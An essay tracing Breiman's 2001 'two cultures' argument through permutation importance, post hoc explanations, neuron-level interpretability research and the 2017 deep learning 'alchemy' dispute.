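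The random-label experiment does not undermine this bound. Describing 50,000 random labels from ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which gives a margin of 107 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound can still be useful for the same network trained on real labels, because the formula depends on the function the network learned, not on all the functions it could have learned.

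Wilson makes a good case that the facts do not contradict statistics. But the formula does not explain why training finds functions that compress well, and a guarantee of "at most 26 points" falls far short of predicting the actual error. Wilson also accepts that neural networks are unusual in other ways, especially in how they learn their own features.

In a 2026 paper on a scientific theory of deep learning, Simon and colleagues took a more ambitious approach called *learning mechanics*. Researchers using this approach study simplified, solvable cases, such as networks with infinitely many units in each layer. They also look for regularities such as scaling laws, which relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data.

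One AI safety researcher replied that people taking this approach had lowered their ambitions so far that the work was no longer interesting. He compared the field to astronomy that could relate the brightness of stars to their mass but not explain what makes them shine. Another researcher answered that theories usually explain very little until enough pieces fit together. He pointed to mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks whose features change during training. He said it reproduces the method real networks learn for adding numbers on a clock face, while the older theory that treats networks as nearly linear does not. The critic became slightly more optimistic after reading more of this work.

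## Getting information out of a black box

Even if a trained network computes a fairly simple function, a doctor can't read it. Breiman's friends in biostatistics raised the same problem with combining many decision trees. They told him that doctors can interpret a logistic regression but not fifty trees hooked together, and that doctors who have to choose between accuracy and interpretability will choose interpretability. Breiman thought this was the wrong choice to offer them. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. People fit models to learn how the inputs relate to the response, and a readable model is only one way to learn that.

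Breiman also claimed that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about nature, even if nobody can understand how the model works. He reasoned that such a model imitates nature's black box more closely. The analyst gets the information out by changing the model's inputs and observing how its outputs change.

### Shuffling one variable at a time

Breiman's method for this is now called *permutation importance*. For each tree in a random forest, the program takes the cases that the tree's training left out, runs them through the tree and counts the errors. Then it shuffles the values of one variable, say blood pressure, among those cases, so that each patient gets someone else's blood pressure but keeps everything else. It runs the altered cases through the same tree and counts again. After doing this for every tree, it reports how much the error rate rose:

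$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{error after shuffling}-\text{error before}}{\text{error before}}$$

If shuffling the blood pressure values raises the error rate from 12% to 18%, a 50% increase, then the importance of blood pressure is 50%. This method doesn't require retraining the model or looking inside it, so it works on any predictor with a test set.

Breiman demonstrated the method on data from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The data included 19 variables for predicting survival. Most of the error rates below are averages over 100 random splits.

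| Method | Variables used | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guess that everyone survives | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 | 14.3% |
| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |

Analysts usually judge the variables in a logistic regression by dividing each weight by its standard error. By that measure, variables 7 and 11 were the most important, but a regression on those two alone predicted worse than guessing that everyone survives. In the forest, variables 12 and 17 stood out by permutation importance. Either one alone gave the forest an error rate of 14.3%, and using both did not lower it. The two are highly correlated, so each can stand in for the other. Breiman gives only their numbers, but in the data set's documentation variable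 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and variable 17 is albumin, a blood protein that a failing liver makes too little of.

Breiman thought this also explained an older puzzle. The 1983 article that warned against fitting 19 variables to these patients had resampled the data 500 times and searched for the important variables each time. None of the four variables from the original medical analysis appeared in more than 60% of the samples, so the article advised readers not to take that list too seriously. Breiman replied that once a search had picked either variable 12 or variable 17, the other added little, which kept both counts low. Efron, who had coauthored the article, pointed out in his comment that 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the samples, but variable 19 on its own appeared in 59%.

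Variable 12, which the forest identified, was useful even in a regression, while the variables the regression ranked highest were useless. But the regression on variable 12 alone also did better than the regression on all 19, closing a third of the gap to the forest, so part of the full regression's error came from estimating 19 weights from 32 deaths. The forest also misclassified only about eight fewer patients than the full regression, and each error rate has a standard error of around 3 points. Breiman also seems to have picked variables 12 and 17 using all 155 patients before testing them on some of the same people, which would make their results look a little too good.

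Breiman applied the same shuffling to the full logistic regression for the same patients. Only the model had changed, but neither variable 12 nor variable 17 was among the top three.

### What "important" means

Efron asked in what sense variables 12, 17 and 19 were "important" or "not important". Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him "on and off for quite a while". Statisticians had always defined importance by a procedure, such as deleting a variable and seeing what happens, and he wrote that no satisfactory theoretical definition existed yet. Hoadley liked the shuffling idea but doubted that anyone could measure importance. He argued from his Ping-Pong theorem that there is always an equally accurate black box that doesn't use a given variable x₁, and that x₁ is unimportant in that box.

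The difficulty shows up in about the simplest example possible. Suppose y = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both with variance 1. Any formula of the form

$$f(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

predicts y perfectly. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with another case's value x₁′, so the prediction is off by a(x₁ − x₁′). The difference between two independent values has variance 2, so shuffling adds 2a² to the average squared error. The table compares this with deleting x₁ and fitting the model again.

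| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Delete x₁ and refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 18 | 8 | 0 |

All four models make the same prediction on every real case, but the importance of x₁ ranges from 0 to 18. Deleting x₁ and refitting does not increase the error, because the new model can use x₂.

Breiman knew that deletion misses variables when two are correlated, and he said that his forests detect both. They do, because each split can choose only from a few random predictors, so some trees use x₁ and others x₂. The forest then behaves roughly like (x₁ + x₂)/2. But the score of each variable drops from 2 to 0.5, and with ten copies used equally it would drop to 0.02, so each variable looks dispensable when many carry the same information. This redundancy may be part of the reason Efron could delete every gene that his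 prostate cancer forest had relied on without losing accuracy.

Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together, so that they still match, raises the prediction error by 2 in all four models. The data therefore show how much the pair matters, but not how to divide that importance between the two variables.

Carolin Strobl and colleagues showed in 2008 that correlation can also raise scores: a variable with no effect of its own can get a high permutation score because it is correlated with variables that do have an effect. To correct this, they proposed shuffling a variable only among cases with similar values of the other variables. In the copied example, such cases all have the same x₁, so the shuffling changes nothing and both variables score zero. They had shown a year earlier that forests' importance measures can also favor variables with many possible values.

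Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou went further in 2021 and advised against ordinary shuffling when variables are correlated. Shuffling creates cases that don't exist, such as a two-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's predictions for them can be almost anything. For example, 3x₁ − 2x₂ predicts perfectly when x₁ and x₂ are equal but can be far off when they differ. Their alternatives include refitting the model without the variable, which takes more computing and still gives zero importance to a variable that has an exact copy.

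Rudin agrees with Breiman that importance scores from an inaccurate model need not reflect how the data arose, but she recommends measures of importance that do not depend on any single model. One such measure compares the best possible predictions with and without variable j:

$$E\big[(y - E[y \mid x_{-j}])^2\big] - E\big[(y - E[y \mid x])^2\big]$$

Here x is all the variables and x₋ⱼ is all except the jth. The formula has one value for a given population, whichever model the analyst uses to estimate it. The value is 0 for x₁ alone and 1 for x₁ and x₂ as a pair, because without both of them the best guess is the average of y. This definition works well enough for someone deciding which blood tests to stop paying for, but it works badly for someone trying to find out what a disease affects. It would give both ascites and albumin a low score because each makes the other redundant.

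### Learning about nature or about the model

Breiman used "information" mainly to mean facts about nature, but permutation importance directly measures only how much one fitted model relies on a variable. If the model is accurate and the shuffled cases are realistic, a high score is also good evidence that the variable helps to predict the outcome in the population studied. But changing the variable might not change the outcome. For example, draining the fluid from a hepatitis patient's abdomen doesn't repair the liver.

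Breiman's second medical example had a worse problem. The data recorded five blood test results for each of 345 people, and how much each person drank. Breiman took the last column of the file to show whether a person's liver malfunction was severe. His forest predicted this column with an error rate of 28%, compared with 42% for always guessing the more common value. It ranked the third and fifth blood tests as the most important. Using the forest's scores of how similar patients were to each other, Breiman found that the "severe" patients fell into two groups, with high and low results on three of the tests. He offered this as the kind of discovery that standard data models can't produce.

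In 2016 James McDermott and Richard Forsyth pointed out that many researchers had misread this file. The last column was a marker that the data's creators had used to divide people into a training set and a test set, and the file contains no diagnosis. So the forest had predicted the column much better than guessing, but the pattern it found was not about severe liver disease. Finding the mistake required knowing where the column came from, which no accuracy figure could show.

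In Breiman's third example, the lymphoma data, the forest scored the importance of each of 4,682 genes. He reported that the scores agreed with those from other algorithmic methods and seemed to show "sharper detail". The agreement is some reassurance, but methods fitted to the same samples can share the same errors, and he did not check the genes against a laboratory experiment.

Breiman's claim is strongest as the warning he gave Efron, not to trust what a model seems to show if it predicts barely better than guessing. High accuracy removes that reason for distrust, but other reasons remain.

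### Explanations added afterwards

Clients and patients often want to know about the model itself, because it made a decision about them. The money manager in Breiman's rejoinder showed his clients decision trees fitted to his neural networks, and told Breiman that this kept them happy.

Researchers now call this a *post hoc explanation*, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. Breiman told the story with apparent approval, but it is also a good illustration of what can go wrong. The clients' money depended on the network, and they were looking at a tree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term *explanatory faithfulness* for how well an explanation fits a model. For a tree g that imitates a network f, the easiest thing to measure is how often they agree:

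$$\text{agreement} = P\big(g(x)=f(x)\big)$$

If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of 1,000 trades, it disagrees on 50, and for those it explains a decision that the fund never made. Rudin argued in a 2019 article that nobody can fully trust such an explanation if it sometimes disagrees with the model, and that an explanation that always agreed could replace the model. The fund could then drop the network and trade with the tree.

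The tree and the network could agree on every past trade and still use different information. If interest rates in two countries have always moved together, the network may rely on one country's rate and the tree on the other's. The clients would find out only when the rates stopped moving together, which is probably when they would most want an explanation.

Other methods, called *attribution* methods, explain one prediction at a time by giving each input a score. For an image network, the scores usually form a map highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the maps. A map that shows what the network learned should change beyond recognition. Some methods passed, but others produced nearly the same map for the randomized network because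 they were mostly tracing edges in the image.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some popular attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, have a more basic limit. If the model can be complicated enough, a user who relies on these methods' scores to infer how the prediction would respond to a change in an input may do no better than random guessing. The theorem covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and some baseline prediction, and whose scores for the sum of two models are the sum of the scores for each.

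A made-up model with a single input, the number of pills a patient takes a day, puts the patient's risk at 10% with no pills and 30% with five. The scores have to add up to the difference, so the pills get +20 points. But the risk with four pills could be 25% or 40%, depending on the shape of the curve between zero and five, and the score would still be +20. A patient therefore can't learn from the score whether taking one pill fewer would lower the risk. Bilodeau and colleagues note that simply running the model on nearby inputs can work better for such questions.

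*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of method, not only attribution, that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate, give it a margin of error and test it against explicit alternatives. These are tools of the data modeling culture that Breiman criticized, now used to study black boxes. They should work better there than they did on faculty salaries, since researchers can rerun a network as often as they like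 and change any part of it.

### Reading individual neurons

A more ambitious approach is to open the model's box. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are causal, open to refutation and about the network's actual parts. The natural parts to start with are its neurons, the simple units in each layer. When a language model processes a text x, neuron i takes on an activation aᵢ(x), and adds

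$$a_i(x)\,w_i$$

to the model's running internal state, where wᵢ is a fixed list of numbers. A researcher can look at which texts make the activation large, or at what adding wᵢ does to the model's next word.

Until recently most researchers thought that reading neurons was a dead end. The usual reason was that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things (Anthropic, 2023). One neuron in Inception v1, an early image network, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text, and studied those features instead. As with the money manager's trees,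 they were reading a model of the original model.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its own evidence, some of which he had helped produce. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the old image network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. He had been able to interpret almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer, but found 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

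For language models, his evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activations, and counts them separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% could not yet be explained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

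The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees such growth as ordinary generalization and treats it as one job with offshoots. He says the exact figure changes with the thresholds and is only a rough guide. Researchers define "one job" by the procedure they use to measure it, which is the same weakness "important" had in 2001.

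Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, used a narrower definition that is easier to test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases it was adding "John" to the output. An automatic description of when the neuron fires had omitted the name.

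Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept the same meaning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The 1% figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it doesn't count neurons that add one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others.

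Others had reached similar conclusions about neurons without Goodfire's data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as a sparse autoencoder does. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. Linsefors expects models to pack concepts together in the running internal state, where space is short, but thinks doing so in the neurons too would cause too much interference.

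Goodfire's technical follow-up comes closest to testing explanations in a way Breiman would have recognized. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of each neuron in another Qwen model, then checked whether the description predicts what the neuron does. Given only the description, a second AI could tell a passage that makes the neuron fire from a random one with 95% accuracy. Random passages are an easy comparison, since almost any hint of a neuron's topic, such as Colorado, rules out most of them. New texts written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues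 concede that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

They also switched off the weakest 92% of activations in the parts of the model they studied, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a critic posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise to 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

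These counts show how far reading neurons is from understanding a model. Every question in a random forest is readable, but Breiman still gave forests an F for interpretability because nobody can follow thousands of questions at once. A network with 286,000 clearly labeled neurons active on every token is much harder to follow. Computers may be able to search such labels for people, which would be useful, but that is a different kind of understanding from reading Hoadley's scorecard.

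Some critics also doubt the labels. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, wants them tested on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safety training. Interpretability was meant to anticipate behavior in new situations, so explanations, like predictions, need a test set from unfamiliar conditions. An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that in AlexNet, the image network from 2012, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could object that newer designs are easier to read. In the news report on his essay, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers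 understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work inside.

Even a full account of a network's neurons would only be information about the model. If the Pittsburgh researchers had found the part of their network that lowered the predicted risk for asthma patients, they could have removed it and perhaps looked for others like it. But they would still have had to ask the hospitals why those patients survived.

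Two of the largest teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding out why they misbehaved.

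## How far the deep learning dispute repeats the 2001 dispute

Deep learning researchers were arguing about whether they needed to understand their methods long before the interpretability teams lowered their ambitions. At the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time award for an older paper, and in the acceptance speech Rahimi charged that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2018), in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, Rahimi meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He wrote that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them, as with the steam engine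 and thermodynamics. He compared using only methods with a theory behind them to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing they are somewhere else.

### Efron's two rules and Breiman's mousetrap

In his 2001 comment, Efron warned that numerical experiments without theory are "prone to faddish wandering", and he offered two rules about them. The first was that new methods always look better than old ones. He thought researchers could easily cheat without meaning to, by picking favorable examples or by tuning the new method more carefully than the "dull old standard". The second was that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones.

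Tuning a new method more than an old one can make the new one look better even when it isn't, because the best of many scores on one test set is partly luck. Suppose both methods are 90% accurate, whatever their settings. If a researcher tries two settings of the old method and 50 of the new one on the same 1,000 test cases, and the scores vary independently, the new method's best score will on average be 1.6 percentage points higher than the old method's best.

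Efron's first rule has held up well for medical records, where the average advantage of machine learning over logistic regression disappeared once reviewers counted only the fair comparisons. On ImageNet, however, the newer networks really were better, and they kept their lead on photos not used for tuning.

In his reply to Efron, Breiman called his own attitude to new methods pragmatic: "Prove that you've got a better mousetrap and I'll buy it," as long as the proof was concrete and convincing. He had gone to his first NIPS conference in 1992 full of "grim skepticism", because he thought neural networks had been overhyped, as AI had been before them. He came away a believer after many talks showed networks solving difficult prediction problems with better test-set accuracy than anything he had seen. His judgment of neural networks turned out to be right, though a neural network conference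 is not the best place to check Efron's first rule, because few speakers there report that the old method won.

LeCun's argument in 2017 was close to Breiman's. Breiman had complained that statisticians' commitment to data models kept them away from interesting problems. LeCun complained that a demand for guarantees had led machine learning researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. Nobody could prove that training a neural network would converge, so researchers turned to *convex* methods, where training can't get stuck in a poor solution. But support vector machines are a convex method, and in 2001 Breiman had used them to show how much good theory could achieve.

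Rahimi and Recht sounded more like Efron. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), their follow-up to the speech, called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. It also described a case that reverses Efron's first rule by making the old method look better. Because engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, a new training method may reduce the training error faster and still give a worse test error. The scores alone can't show whether the old method is actually better.

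Complicated methods are also hard to criticize if nobody tests the explanations that come with them. Jacob Steinhardt admitted to giving an untested explanation himself in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which he wrote with Zachary Lipton. He had stated in a 2017 paper that high dimensionality and many irrelevant features give an attacker more room to construct attacks on a model, but he had not run any experiment to measure the effect of dimensionality.

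### An argument among prediction people

In 2001 Breiman still had to persuade statisticians to report accuracy on unseen cases. By 2017 both sides of the deep learning dispute took test sets for granted, and Rahimi and Recht complained that empirical work had come to mean little more than "beating benchmarks". They wanted researchers to put more effort into finding out why a method scored well, without giving up testing or slowing down invention.

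The two disputes also concerned different gaps in understanding. Breiman and Cox disagreed about how to learn what happens in nature's box, whereas Rahimi was talking about the model itself and how engineers train it. One of his examples was batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers. Rahimi and Recht agreed that it works amazingly well in practice, but they didn't understand it. A data modeler would assume a probability mechanism for how photographs arise, but that probably wouldn't have helped them much.

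Their remedy was different too. They thought the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", and they wanted controlled experiments like those of physicists. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. He said experts talked about whole models instead of small building blocks, so their work looked like magic to newcomers. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let others catch up with experts like LeCun.

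One of the speech's own examples shows the value of tracking down a cause. The speech had described three cases of instability in gradient descent, one of which involved a change in how a program rounded numbers. A colleague then found out what had gone wrong. The program used Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, which at step t divides by

$$1-\beta_2^{\,t}$$

The setting β₂ was supposed to be 0.999, so the program should have divided by 1 − β₂, or 0.001, at the first step. Because the new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, it divided by zero instead. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was a software bug and not evidence about the algorithm. They stood by the other two cases, in which adding numbers in a different order could make training reach a very different solution.

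If one has to choose, the critics of 2017, Rahimi and Recht, followed Breiman more than Efron, and so did LeCun. Rahimi and Recht shared Efron's distrust of success that nobody can explain, but he thought experiments would lack direction without theory, and they put experiments first. Their questions were also closer to those of Breiman, who had asked in 1995 why heavily parameterized networks don't overfit and who agreed with Efron that algorithms needed more theory. The 2001 dispute was mainly about whether to join the prediction culture, whereas in 2017 people inside that culture were arguing about how much explanation they owed each other.

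LeCun told Rahimi to work on the theory himself if he was unhappy with it. Rahimi replied that Moritz Hardt had given him the same advice a year earlier, but that the task was too big for a small group. Recht and Hardt had already made a start in 2016, when they and three others trained networks on random labels. Recht later led the rebuilding of ImageNet's test set. Belkin and colleagues also used the random features from the prize-winning paper to demonstrate double descent on handwritten digits.

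### Norvig, Chomsky and the handshakes

Neither LeCun's reply nor the two written follow-ups to the speech mention Breiman or Efron. The two disputes are similar, but that isn't evidence that the people in the second had learned from the first. An argument like this may come up whenever a method works much better than anyone can explain.

But six years before the speech, Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google, had explicitly used Breiman's paper in a dispute over statistical models of language. At a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticized people who apply such models. He said their notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data", was new in the history of science. Norvig answered him at length in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He considered Breiman's paper the most relevant contribution to the discussion. In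 his view, Chomsky was objecting to the algorithmic culture, whose models describe what happens but not why.

Norvig wanted to show that simple rules about language are often wrong. In a trillion words of English text, the spelling rule "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words such as "science" and "society". Norvig also tested Chomsky's argument from the 1950s that word statistics could not distinguish the grammatical sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, because neither had ever occurred. He trained a crude statistical model on books from 1800 to 1954, before Chomsky's example appeared. The model assigned the grammatical version a probability about 10,000 times that of the reversed one.

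Another of his examples works better for the opposing side. If n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is

$$h=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A table that lists the answer for every n from 0 to 9 is as accurate as the formula, and no test on the present court could tell the two apart. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 handshakes and the table would give no answer. Norvig accepts that the formula is more useful in such a case. Cox made much the same point in 2001 about predicting under changed conditions.

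Breiman's two cultures don't fit the dispute between Chomsky and Norvig very well. Data modelers begin by assuming a probability mechanism, whereas Chomsky had called the probability of a sentence "an entirely useless" notion. According to Norvig, Chomsky also excluded what people actually say from linguistics, and none of Breiman's four critics suggested anything similar. Norvig spoke well of probabilistic grammars, which build each sentence as a tree of phrases. Such a grammar contains a hypothesis about how sentences are formed, so by Breiman's own test it is closer to a data model than a modern language model is. Norvig's essay still shows that Breiman's vocabulary had reached AI researchers by 2011, before deep learning came to dominate the field.

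They had picked up the habit of judging programs by their predictions much earlier and from another source. According to Jones, most pattern recognition researchers in the late 1960s already cared little whether neural networks resembled the brain, as long as they classified things correctly. A 1968 survey of the field described something like alchemy, in which real problems required "somewhat undignified and haphazard manipulation" before the methods would work.

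Vapnik, whose theory led to support vector machines, came to the same standard in the Soviet Union. He later called the older approach realist, because its aim was to understand how the data arose, and his own instrumentalist, because its only aim was to find the function that fitted the data best. The Soviet and American work came together at Bell Labs in the 1990s. Breiman was important in this history, but deep learning would very probably have adopted test sets without him.

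### Whether deep learning belongs to either culture

Four years after his comments on the alchemy speech, Barak (2022) made the connection to 2001 himself. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he puts machine learning firmly in Breiman's second culture and quotes Efron's admission, in a 2020 paper, that Breiman had been the more prescient of the two. Efron hadn't changed sides completely, and wrote in that 2020 paper that the new algorithms still needed substantial development before scientists could use them routinely. But Barak thinks deep learning differs from the rest of Breiman's second culture, although the equations look the same. He compares training a large network to teaching mathematics to a student.

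Barak compares large networks to students. Doing some algebra problems doesn't make a student worse at calculus, and a large network usually benefits from more varied data. He contrasts this with ordinary statistical fitting, where a mixture of two sources can be harder to learn from than either source alone. Ordinary fitting also brings diminishing returns. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, an analyst who has reached 90% accuracy needs four times as many cases to reach 95%. Barak sees large networks improve in sudden jumps, as students sometimes do when a concept "clicks".

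His best evidence is an experiment with Bansal and Nakkiran on two kinds of image network. They trained one on labeled pictures and the other, a *self-supervised* network, on unlabeled pictures, for example by having it fill in missing parts. They then joined the first layers of the self-supervised network to the remaining layers of the other. If the two had learned to represent pictures in incompatible ways, accuracy should have dropped sharply, but it dropped only a little. Even perfectly compatible networks would lose about 1.5 points if the self-supervised one were 3 points less accurate and supplied half the layers.

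This is the kind of simple experiment Rahimi had asked for, and it is more informative than the comparison with a student, which yields no numerical predictions. Barak himself calls the comparison "hardly perfect." He also draws some contrasts with statistics too sharply. He writes that extra features don't necessarily help a statistical model, but Hastie and colleagues had shown that they can keep reducing the error even in linear regression.

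The statisticians Bradic and Zhu (2021) see a more direct repeat of 2001. In *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"*, they write that deep learning has brought their field to "the same crossroad anew". They link the power of neural networks to having many more parameters than training cases. Barak thinks the networks' absolute size matters instead, which fits language models better, since they have even more training data than parameters. Bradic and Zhu also say that nobody tested neural networks for predictive accuracy at the time of Breiman's paper, but Breiman's account of the 1992 conference contradicts this.

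Their own simulation is more useful. They used random forests as part of an estimate of a treatment's average effect, much as targeted learning does, and checked how often the 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Cases | 2 inputs | 20 inputs | 200 inputs (different setup) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83.5% | 56.6% | 18.5% |
| 6,000 | 94% | 32.5% | 0.1% |

With 200 inputs, the estimates converged to a wrong value, and more data only narrowed the interval around it. Bradic and Zhu had tuned the forests by cross-validation, as Breiman would have advised. They don't know the cause, but suspect forests improve too slowly as the data grow.

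Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020), in *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, claim that the gap between the cultures has been growing, especially since deep learning, but they don't measure it. Their method borrows from both cultures. They invented data in which some cases follow y = x plus noise and the others y = −x plus noise. When x is 2, y is usually near 2 or −2, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0. It is also 0 for every other x, so an analyst who looked only at such predictions would conclude that x is useless. Mukhopadhyay and Wang instead estimate how likely each value of y is for a given x, then run a goodness-of-fit test on held-out cases.

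### Recht returns to Breiman

In October 2026 Recht discussed Breiman's paper in a graduate seminar on forecasting. In *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, Recht (2026) calls the paper a "prophetic warning", agrees with it, and says he struggles to justify stochastic models. His students didn't need persuading. They would now use a neural network for every problem on Breiman's list of consulting jobs, whereas in 2001 even a decision tree was controversial.

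Recht sides with Breiman, though he helped accuse the field of alchemy in 2017. These positions are compatible because he asked then only for better experiments and explanations, not for data models. He also has some sympathy for modelers, who he thinks want more than predictions. People who know how every part of something works can imagine how it would behave in new situations, including ones an adversary creates.

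Recht rejects the opposite inference, that people who predict well must understand. Here he disagrees with Breiman, who trusted accurate models to show which variables matter. Astronomy is a good example for Recht's side. As Barak recounts, Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the center, predicted the planets' positions better than Copernicus's first system, in which the planets moved in circles around the sun. If astronomers had judged the two systems on unseen observations, they would have chosen Ptolemy's, even though it was wrong about the earth's position.

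Recht doesn't expect to understand a network by looking inside it either. He thinks almost everything people want to interpret lies in the data and the training goal. He writes that reading the weights is like trying to understand a book from the bits in its zip file. His title looks like an answer to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which appeared the same month, but he doesn't mention it.

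The zip file is a poor comparison for the recent work on neurons. Changing one bit of a zip file mostly corrupts it, whereas researchers can switch off a neuron and check whether the model's behavior changes as they predicted from their description of the neuron. Recht himself recommends interventions like this. The data and the training goal also don't fully determine how a model behaves. D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of an image network with the same data and goal, and the copies still differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures. To explain the difference, researchers have to study the weights, or at least the behavior they produce. Norvig agreed in 2011 that nobody can understand billions of parameters one at a time, but he thought people could learn from a model's behavior by looking at where it succeeds and fails.

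Recht has a stronger case when the aim is to understand the world rather than the network, as with Cox's question about X-rays and cancer. He argues that people who rely on data can improve their understanding only by getting new data, and that the fast way to get them is to act and see which explanations hold up. He finds most forecasting too passive to improve understanding this way. His impression is that the most dedicated forecasters think the best they can do is place bets or write open letters.

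## What test results and inspection tell those who oversee AI

Breiman and Recht wrote mainly for people who build models. Regulators, doctors and rejected borrowers have to judge a model somebody else built, often without knowing how it works. They can look at the model's results or ask for an explanation of how it produces them.

### Kinds of opacity

A model is *opaque* to people who can see its outputs but can't tell how it produces them from the inputs. *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or government may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the expertise to understand it. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to follow, because optimization over a huge number of dimensions produces rules that don't match the way humans reason.

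A scorecard like Hoadley's can be opaque to a borrower because the lender keeps the points secret, or because the borrower has never heard of logistic regression. An expert who has the points can follow it easily. Hoadley's colleague built a neural network on the same data, and probably nobody, including the colleague, could follow it.

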